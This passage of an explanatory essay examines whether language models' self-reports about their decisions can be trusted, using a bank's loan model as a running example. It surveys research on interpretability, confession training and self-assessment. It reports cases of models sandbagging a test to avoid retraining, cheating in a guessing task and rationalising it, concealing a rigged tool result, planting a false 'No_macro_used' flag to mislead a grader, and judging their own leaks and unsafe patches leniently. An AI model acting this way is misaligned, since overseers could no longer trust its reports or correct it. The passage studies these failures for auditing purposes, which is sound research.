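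The researchers could detect some motives only after removing others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. Once several other reasons for a warning were gone, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. An auditor who tested only one factor at a time would have concluded that the country made no difference.

Aditya and Gerson also asked the model to rank its motives. It usually put human rights first, legal compliance second and investor protection fourth. This does not strictly contradict the notes, since a motive can be present every time without being the strongest. The ranking agreed with the experiment on the importance of ethics, so part of the problem was the first question, which let the model list every motive without weighing them. Here, rewording the interface made the report more useful without any change to the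 reporter.

#### When a change tests the wrong thing

These experiments depend on each edit changing only what the researchers intended. To remove the ethical content, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles, which may also have made the company look less exposed to lawsuits. They checked the edit by looking at the model's notes, where human rights no longer appeared and ethical motives had fallen from 84% to 26%. This is useful evidence, but the notes come from the same model whose reports the experiment was meant to check.

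In another scenario, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would lead to retraining. To test whether it had misunderstood the task, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability. It still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had treated the warning about retraining as more important than the new sentence. More thorough clarifications cut the rate of underperformance to about 6% or less, which made confusion a better explanation than self-preservation.

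Self-reports conflicted more sharply in a third scenario, where Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by guessing. In 76.8% of runs, it cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When asked afterwards whether its own action had been legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when the question described the action in the third person. Aditya and Gerson interpret this as rationalisation, which would fit the favourable bias in first-person predictions. The behaviour does not show whether they are right, because a model could open the file believing that this was allowed or knowing that it was not. The rules of the task can show which answer was correct, but not what the model thought the rules were when it acted.

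### Limits of behavioural tests

Rare behaviour is difficult to measure. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of blackmail, leaks and similar acts by agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in 20 runs of each of 24 conditions. If every run carried the same risk, 480 harmless runs would still be compatible with a harmful act in about 0.6% of runs. An auditor would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Testing may therefore be unable to show whether "never" or "very rarely" is the correct report.

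The specification may also be missing or disputed. Measuring how often a model promotes a religion, warns investors or refuses a request does not determine how often it should. People who disagree about the right behaviour could accept the same measurements and blame different parts. In the case of the funding email, one person might see the warnings as good conduct and another as a breach of the instruction to make the pitch compelling.

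Test scenarios may differ from real use in ways that change the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations, then measured how the tested models behaved in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the original evaluations, so observing a model in a similar-looking situation predicted its behaviour little better than asking the model. Showing the original items to the model that wrote the scenarios did not help (+0.11). In the test of blackmail and leaks, it lowered the correlation from +0.56 to +0.27, because the new scenarios copied the format of the originals but rarely the pressure that had led to the harmful acts.

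## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

Measuring behaviour can expose a false report, but it can't show where in the network the error arose. It also can't distinguish a grounded report from a stored fact that happens to be correct. When one network serves as both policy and reporter, an auditor who needs to settle either question has to examine the computation between the prompt and the answer. That requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

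### Changing a network's internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Anyone who runs the model can record the activations, or overwrite them partway through and see how the output changes.

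*Ablation* removes a part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero. If the bank's model stops using postcodes after an engineer removes part of layer 20, it needed that part to use them. The result can mislead, because the removal may disrupt unrelated processing and other parts may compensate for the loss.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from a different run. Suppose applications A and B differ only in their postcodes, and the model approves A but refuses B. The auditor runs B again, substituting the activation from A at one place in the network. If the model now approves B, that place carries information about the postcode that affects the decision. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar swap. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a representation of Texas among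 its activations. When they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Testing every place in this way takes a separate run for each. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if an activation moved slightly. If an activation has the value a in one run and a′ in the other, the estimated effect of swapping it is

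(a′ − a) × (rate of change of the output with a).

The estimate is accurate only if the rate stays roughly constant between a and a′, so researchers often average the rate over several steps in between.

An auditor can measure how a patch affects a report as well as a decision. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of effects for one patched activation. The auditor has to keep the visible text of the decision the same, or the report might change just because the decision did.

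| Decision | Report on the postcode | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both draw on this state, so a false report probably goes wrong later, when the model puts the state into words |
| Changes | Stays the same | The report does not draw on this state |
| Stays the same | Changes | The report draws on something that does not drive the decision |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The relevant state is elsewhere, or other parts compensated |

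### Good decisions and bad reports in one network

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared the internal causes of a model's decisions and of its reports about them. They built on the experiment in which models learned random preference weights and then reported them in a separate conversation. Their version used 100 invented characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chose between washing machines according to noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute had a hidden weight between −100 and 100, and the value of an option was

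U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅,

where the p's are the weights and the x's are the option's attributes, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, on the characters' choices between pairs of options. The training data never stated the weights.

Two scores use the weights implied by the model's choices. The decision score is their correlation with the true hidden weights, and faithfulness is their correlation with the weights the model reported. At checkpoint 1000, the decision score was already 0.82, but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, the decision score had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

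The earlier checkpoint therefore had a fairly good policy and a bad reporter in the same network. Smaller models in the Qwen3 family eventually chose about as well as the large one but did not learn to report their preferences well. Two of them had negative faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to reverse their real preferences. When the researchers let the 32B model reason before answering, its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, so some of the fault at checkpoint 1000 may come from making the model answer at once. They tried this on only one training run.

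#### Where the preferences sit

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers step by step, starting from either end. These ablations affected the later checkpoint five or six layers earlier than checkpoint 1000, so its preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network. A possible simple explanation is that the part of the network that puts preferences into words can use only what earlier layers have computed, and at checkpoint 1000 the preferences were computed too late for it to use.

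To test this, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, whose reports had been poor after they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful. Training only later layers left faithfulness near zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer parameters. The network contained the right information, but the reporter could not reach it, which would be an access fault (L3) in Blandfort and Pawar's pipeline. It is still unclear why the preferences change during training.

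#### Comparing the causes of decisions and reports

The researchers then asked whether someone could recognise a faithful reporter without checking its answers. They trained small adapters, each for one new character, on top of the early and late checkpoints. After dropping unclear cases, they had 32 pairs. Both adapters in a pair had learned from the same data and had decision scores of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was above 0.9 for the adapter on the late checkpoint and below 0.3 for the one on the early checkpoint.

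For each adapter, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each of its parts contributed to the decisions and how much it contributed to the self-reports. The *attribution similarity* is the cosine of the angle between these two lists of scores. Suppose an adapter had three parts with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for decisions. Self-report scores of 1, 3 and 0 would give a similarity of 0.6, and scores of 0, 1 and 3 would give 0.1.

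The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, the adapter's influence peaked at layer 38 for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it peaked at layer 38 for self-reports but at layer 49 for decisions. This fits the idea that the preferences came too late to be reported.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and tested the model on the other task. The unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

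A low similarity means the parts of the model that shape its decisions have little influence on its reports. The reporter is then probably not using the policy's state, because the parts that produce that state would otherwise affect the reports too. The report could still be correct, for instance if the model had stored a separate fact about its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator". A low similarity is therefore evidence that a report is not grounded, but only weak evidence that it is false.

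They consider a high score sufficient evidence of faithfulness, which seems too generous outside their experiment because the score doesn't depend on what the report says. Plisiecki and colleagues proposed that training makes assistants withhold some claims about themselves. If a model read its policy's state correctly but denied it because of that training, the same parts could drive both the decision and the denial.

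#### How far the result reaches

All the faithful adapters used the late checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones used the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have contributed to the gap. Comparing the 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, and there the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375).

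The scores also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If both groups followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.18 would misclassify about 27% of the faithful adapters and 16% of the unfaithful ones. An auditor usually has one model to judge, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distinguish groups of adapters but not classify individual ones.

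The setting is also narrow. Five weights describe each character's preferences completely, whereas a bank's model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that no short list of weights could capture. The researchers measured attribution similarity only on Qwen3. They repeated the training and the ablations on Google's Gemma-4. A faithful adapter also stored its preferences early there, but faithfulness did not lag behind decisions as it had in Qwen3.

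### Could the model have inferred the answer from the prompt?

A report may appear to depend on a model's internal state when the prompt alone would be enough to produce it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found this problem in experiments that derive labels from a model's activations. The experimenters compute a label from the activations for each sentence in a set about everyday behaviour. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. The model might succeed without access to its activations if the labels can be predicted from the sentences themselves, for example if one label mostly goes with unethical acts.

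To check, the paper used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a list of numbers. It gave the probe only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The probe's predictions were at least as accurate as those of two Llama models. The paper also created labels that depended on the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. On these labels, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

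In another experiment, prompts contradicted facts the models had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict which of three strength levels their own internal "belief" fell into, and were right in 42 to 54% of cases. A probe given only the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right in 50 to 57%.

This criticism doesn't apply to Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, because their prompts contain no information about the random preferences. It would apply to the bank, because if its model reports that income mattered most to a decision, anyone could have guessed that from the application. An auditor should compare the model's reports with the predictions of another model given only the same text.

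Researchers can also change the model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes to match. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* did this by adding a pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought, which it sometimes did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* repeated the test on open models and added runs in which the activations were unchanged but the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Two models that had detected injected concepts often reported an injection in these runs too. When Llama-3.1-70B could also choose "textual manipulation" as an answer, it did little better than chance. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual.

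*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It compared normal and altered runs, varied where the change occurred, and found that the reports depended causally on the internal change. The two results are compatible because a report can respond to a change without distinguishing it from others, as a smoke alarm responds to both a fire and burnt toast. *Can LLMs Introspect?* counts a report as introspection only if the model also represents its own states as such. An auditor doesn't need that, but does need a report that responds to the particular state in question and not to any disturbance.

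A causal link may also run through text that anyone can read. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a Gemini model that correctly judged its sampling temperature to be low because its recent answers had been consistent. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. Such a report adds little for an auditor, who could have drawn the same conclusion from the same answers.

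*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses several controls that would help here. It compares a model's reports after a real intervention with those after a sham one and after a random disturbance of similar impact. It also tests an observer that reads only the visible output and a probe on the same activations. If the probe detects information that the report omits, that information is present in the network but doesn't reach the answer.

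### Does the report stay tied to the right state?

Some self-reports are about imagined situations, such as how the model would answer if its internal state were different. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, tested whether such reports depend on the state named in the question or on examples in the prompt.

The experimenters steered three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to 20 questions. They then asked the unsteered models to report what they would answer if steered towards, say, joy. Some prompts included four sample answers from the wrong state, such as anger. The experimenters measured *source pull*, the report's word overlap with the wrong state's answer minus its overlap with the right state's answer. A positive number means the report was closer to the wrong state's answer.

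| Prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sample answers | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Samples from the wrong state | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Same kind of samples, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Same kind of samples, falsely labelled | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The wrong examples pulled all three models' reports towards the wrong state. In a stricter format that required the models to first state which condition the examples came from, correct labels brought the pull close to zero. False labels produced a clear pull in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

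The effects are small. The steered answers scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so the wrong examples moved Llama's reports by only about 14% of the possible distance. The design is also a problem, because the unsteered model was never in the state it had to describe and could only predict its answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hypothetical reports than about reports on a decision the model has just made.

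The paper also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. For any pattern of answers that a grounded reporter gives across different prompts, one can construct a reporter that gives the same answers from the prompts alone. An auditor therefore can't distinguish the two by their accuracy on those prompts. To find out whether a report depends on the internal state or the prompt, the auditor has to change each while holding the other fixed. If the bank's model denies using postcodes only when the prompt contains sample denials, those samples are probably producing the denial.

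### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own computation comes from March 2025, when Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

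Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the policy works, but the reporter repeats people's explanations instead of describing the model's own method. Checking the answer would not reveal this, since both methods give 95. The wording of the question may also be part of the problem, because "How did you work that out?" is often a request for a method that justifies the result, and the school method does that.

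Tracing can also support a model's account. When Claude wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, the trace contained the intermediate step Claude described. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have done.

This tracing method captured only part of the computation, even on short prompts, and researchers needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that such a trace comes from a substitute network trained to imitate the original model. The Dallas experiment is convincing because the change also had the predicted effect on the original model.

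### Decoders that put activations into words

A later arithmetic test, on a much stronger model, also produced an answer that didn't match its apparent source. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed that the tool had returned 491.

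The researchers examined the model with a natural language autoencoder, the kind of decoder that puts an activation into words and then rebuilds the activation from them. Training rewards descriptions that let the second part, the *reconstructor*, come close to the original. If h is the original activation, h′ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²).

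A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The decoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. A separate trace of the computation supported this, showing that both numbers influenced the final answer but 491 influenced it more. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the mismatch then and had not planned to deceive.

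In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The script itself proves this self-report false. The decoder's descriptions added a possible reason by presenting the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that auditors now commonly use these decoders before a model's release, and cites the audit of Claude Opus 4.8 as an example.

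#### Identifying a state without explaining it

The decoders often make things up. When a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust recurring themes more than details and give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. They imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the description would score about as well without the claim about softening bad news, or with that claim replaced by a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class. Changing the activation and watching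 the output could show which claim is right, because the two claims predict different effects.

An experiment on a small model supports this objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two decoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained normally and one that started from deliberately false descriptions. Their reconstruction scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, although a language model judged only 0.7% of the second decoder's claims plausible. The normal decoder's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as it learned to reconstruct activations. Both decoders usually quoted the latest token correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

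Larger models seem to have better decoders. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible, even though its reconstruction score was only 0.61. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that rewards descriptions for capturing the range of activations that would fit them, which slows the growth of false claims.

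These figures all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model believes or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested indirectly whether their decoder detects a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. The decoder mentioned evaluation more often in tests than in ordinary use, and making the test prompts more realistic usually reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state represented only the prompts' artificial style. This seems right, and it limits what decoders can show about motives. The bank's question is easier because an auditor can test the effect of a postcode on a decision.

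### When the decoder contradicts the model

Suppose the bank's model reports that the postcode did not affect a refusal, but the decoder's description of an activation just before the decision mentions a poor district. Both could be right, since the model may represent the district without using it in the decision. Otherwise, the decoder may have described a district that the activation does not represent, or the model's report may be false.

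The auditor can first check whether the district fits the application and whether the theme recurs at neighbouring tokens. If both hold, the auditor can change "poor district" to "wealthy district" in the description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and push the real activation in the direction of the difference between the two rebuilt ones. If this turns the refusal into an approval, and random pushes of the same size don't, the model can use information about the district in this decision, and its denial becomes doubtful. The auditor should then run a paired test to confirm that changing the postcode itself has the same effect.

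Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this technique on a rhyming couplet. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match in about half the attempts. A failed push would therefore not show that the postcode has no effect on the bank's model, especially as the decoder reads only one layer and the postcode may matter in another.

For a question as specific as this one, the auditor could have run the paired test first and skipped the decoder. Decoders are more useful when nobody knows what to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and a decoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

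Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a decoder to a follow-up question. The decoder sees only a single activation, so it has less material for constructing an explanation after the fact. Its training also rewards it for describing the activation fully, so it may reveal things the model would hide. Both reasons are plausible but unproven, and a decoder that starts as a copy of the model may share some of its habits of description. An auditor should treat the contradiction as a reason to test the model's denial, not as proof that the denial is false.

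A model can also admit something that the decoder's descriptions never mention. In one test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Its suspicion that this was a test showed up more often in its written reasoning than in the decoder's descriptions. The researchers decoded only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. If the bank's model admits to using postcodes, the auditor should not dismiss the admission just because a decoder found nothing.

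## Do the policy and its reporters fail independently?

The loan example gave the bank's policy and reporter separate fault rates and multiplied them, which requires that the two fail independently. The audit of eight runs replaced the reporter but kept the policy, which requires that an engineer can change one without changing the other. Both assumptions are reasonable for separate chips on a circuit board but doubtful for a language model in which one set of weights serves as both policy and reporter.

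### What the assumptions do to the numbers

Two faults are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. With priors of 0.10 for a faulty policy and 0.20 for a faulty reporter, the probability that both are faulty is 0.02 if the faults are independent. Under that assumption, the contradiction between the chat window and the form raised the probability that the policy was faulty only from 0.10 to 0.11.

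Suppose instead that 60% of systems with a faulty policy also have a faulty reporter, while the two overall rates stay the same. The probability that both are faulty is then 0.06, and the reporter's fault rate among systems with a sound policy drops to 0.14/0.90, or 0.156. Repeating the calculation over all 13 sets of faults that explain the displays gives a probability of 0.26 that the policy is faulty. The 60% is invented, like the other rates, but under this assumption the same contradiction becomes a good reason to test the policy.

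A shared misunderstanding could produce this kind of dependence by causing both the breach and the false report. If the bank's model does not treat district names as postcodes, it may use district names in its decisions and also deny using postcodes.

The theory of mutual testing defines a unit as "a well-identifiable portion of the system", and a policy and reporter in one network do not fit that definition. Dividing the network more finely does not produce clearly separate parts either, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Atkinson and colleagues' results even suggest that good reporting goes with more overlap, since decisions and reports shared more causes in the faithful adapters. A grounded report has to draw on the policy's own state, so a better-informed reporter may be harder to treat as a separate component.

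### Training the reporter can change the policy

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how a repair can spread. In this model, the shared part of a network represents the postcode with strength w, and the postcode affects decisions with the same strength. The reporter gives the effect as r × w. At the start, w = 0.4 and r = 0.5, so the reported effect is 0.2 when the real one is 0.4.

A developer measures the real effect as 0.4 and trains the model to report that value. Training reduces the squared error (rw − 0.4)² by adjusting both r and w, and both rise. If the steps are very small, w² − r² keeps its starting value of −0.09, and training stops at about w = 0.60 and r = 0.67. The model now reports 0.40, but the real effect has become 0.60. If the developer had frozen w, r would have risen to 1 and the report would have been correct.

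A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, so the side effect could be much smaller or larger. Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect when they fine-tuned four models to predict their own answers. They used yes-or-no questions in 151 categories and recorded each model's *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often the model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting it. Each training example showed a few questions of one type and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The right answer was the model's own measured rate.

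The table gives results for 40 categories left out of training. The first three numeric columns are correlations between a model's predictions and its behaviour, and drift is the size of the change in the gap.

| Model | Before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
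| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

Training improved all four reporters but also changed all four policies. Llama's gap shifted by about 27 percentage points, although the training was only meant to teach it to describe itself. The more a model's behaviour changed, the more its score depended on whether the researchers compared its predictions with its old behaviour or its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly describes its old behaviour, but in these figures that description fits Qwen better, because Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. An auditor who checked the trained reporters against records of the old behaviour would have rated Qwen too high and Llama too low.

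One remedy is to measure the behaviour again and repeat the training until both the behaviour and the reports stop changing. Gemma had almost stopped changing after one round. A model that drifts as much as Llama might need many rounds and could lose other abilities in the process.

A change in the policy can also make a repair look better than it is. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But the correlation for predictions based only on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more like them. Only the remaining 0.29 was an improvement specific to Gemma's reports about itself.

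The improvements were also narrow. In another version, the researchers trained models to predict a property of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about rates of behaviour hardly improved (from +0.18 to +0.19). Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the network already represents its next response in its activations, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. Under this hypothesis, a rate across many situations exists only as the policy itself, and training can at best add a stored fact about it.

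### Teaching a model to confess

Developers usually want a reporter that admits faults rather than one that predicts rates. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each conversation, the model answered a question and then, when asked, said truthfully whether its answer was true. Half of the conversations contained a wrong answer.

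They tested the result on long tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a secret objective, such as steering a student to a suspicious link, and told the model not to reveal it. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having such an objective. The trained model's admissions separated runs with a secret objective from runs without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. However, these reports described what the prompt had told the model to do, whether or not the model had succeeded. A bank that wants to know how its policy uses postcodes needs a different kind of report, because the policy may have no such instruction to reveal.

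The method also damages the policy. Li and colleagues trained the model on its first answers as well as its admissions, so they were deliberately teaching it to make mistakes. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later measured the effect on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, and one trained with their own similar version got 48% wrong. GPT-4.1 without this training got 9% wrong when asked again.

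They tried to prevent this by replacing the invented errors with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gives on its own. The error rate fell to 11%, but much of the honesty was lost too. In one test, the prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on invented errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training.

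The reason is unclear. Mistakes that the model made often and those it made only occasionally led to equally poor results, which counts against the idea that the model believed its own mistakes and so learned nothing about honesty from being trained to disown them. Chaurasia and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, so the trade-off may not hold for other models. They also point out that the method does not work if the training leaves out the wrong answers, which suggests that leaving them out is not a simple way to avoid the damage.

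An auditor could still train a copy of the model for questioning and leave the deployed model unchanged. The copy's admissions would be about a slightly different policy, so the auditor should treat them as leads and check them on the deployed model.

### Does a separate channel help?

A channel reserved for honest answers might let a model keep its other habits without carrying them into its self-reports. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in research on dishonest models (*Alignment Science Blog*, November 2025). Ordinary training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings the training had not covered. In three of these, other training had taught the models to lie. The researchers also marked off an "honest only" block in the output and trained it in several ways, such as giving it a distinctive style. None of these beat general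 honesty training followed by a request to use the block. The models also lied in the block about the same facts they lied about in their ordinary answers.

This seems to show one fault affecting two channels, but a model trained to call the sky green may no longer represent it as blue, in which case an honest channel would also report green. *Did you lie?* looked for this problem in seven families of models trained to misbehave, and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, general honesty training recovered some of the true information, so that information must have survived. The answers that were still false after this training might be due to a dishonest reporter or a missing fact.

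A model that gives a faulty answer can sometimes still judge that answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that had learned to censor certain topics by asking them to classify their own responses as truthful or deceptive. This simple method was a strong baseline for detecting lies. Extra honesty training improved detection for one model but not for another.

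The results for confessions are more encouraging. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write the separate compliance reports described earlier. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model complied, so it doesn't show how often the reporter missed a breach. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its breaches if it broke its instructions half the time, but 22% if it did so a fifth of the time. An auditor would test for independence by comparing the reporter's error rate after breaches with its error rate after compliant answers.

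According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it also means that the policy and the reporter failed for the same reason, as in the example of the district names. Rewarding honesty does not help a model admit a breach it has not recognised.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why confessing might be easier than cheating. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, a true one earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader should accept it that often, since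 the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

In one experiment that fits this argument, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader increasingly accepted these false labels. A grader of the same quality scored the model's confessions, yet the model eventually admitted almost all of its failures. The reporter therefore improved even as the policy got worse. The experiment was not repeated without confession training, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from that training.

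Other researchers questioned whether the training had made the model more honest, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it. OpenAI's team then found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's failed confessions either. In a further analysis with an improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that the trained model was more likely to state clearly that a breach had occurred, whereas the untrained model had often been unsure. But the trained model seemed to do worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. It usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a high score. The improvement could therefore come from more thorough checking rather than greater honesty. A bank would benefit from either, but only greater honesty would help if the model had a reason to hide something.

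The surest way to protect the policy is to put the reporter in weights that are off while the policy works. But Dietz and colleagues found that their adapter was less accurate when it turned on only after the answer, probably because the policy had already dropped information that only a reviewer needed. Their other version, which is also active during rereading, can recover such information but alters the states it reads.

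### Models go easier on their own work

Leniency can also make a reporter's errors depend on the policy's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge actions in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model judged the action either in the response that produced it or in its next one.

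On coding tasks, the models rated the correctness of their own patches (proposed code changes) from 0 to 10, and automatic tests then showed which patches worked. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 when the model gave the rating in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the response after the patch, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response as the patch. In another setting, a comment in the code had led the model to write an unsafe patch, and the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

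The extra leniency went mostly to bad work. Ratings of GPT-5's failing patches rose more than ratings of its working ones, so the reporter was least reliable where the policy had failed. Multiplying their separate error rates would miss this. In some of the largest individual changes, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 after it had leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

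Just telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was much weaker when another model or a person had actually produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions once deployed. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so the size of the effect in late 2026 is uncertain.

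These results conflict with one argument for confessions. Barak and colleagues expect a reporter in the same conversation to benefit from access to the activations behind the answer, but say they have yet to test how much this helps. Khullar and colleagues found that judgements made in the same conversation are more lenient, though they tested models without confession training. The bank's auditor can ask for a judgement in the original conversation and again in a new one. If the new judgement is harsher, the auditor should check the decision itself before accepting the original judgement.

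### Do more reporters help?

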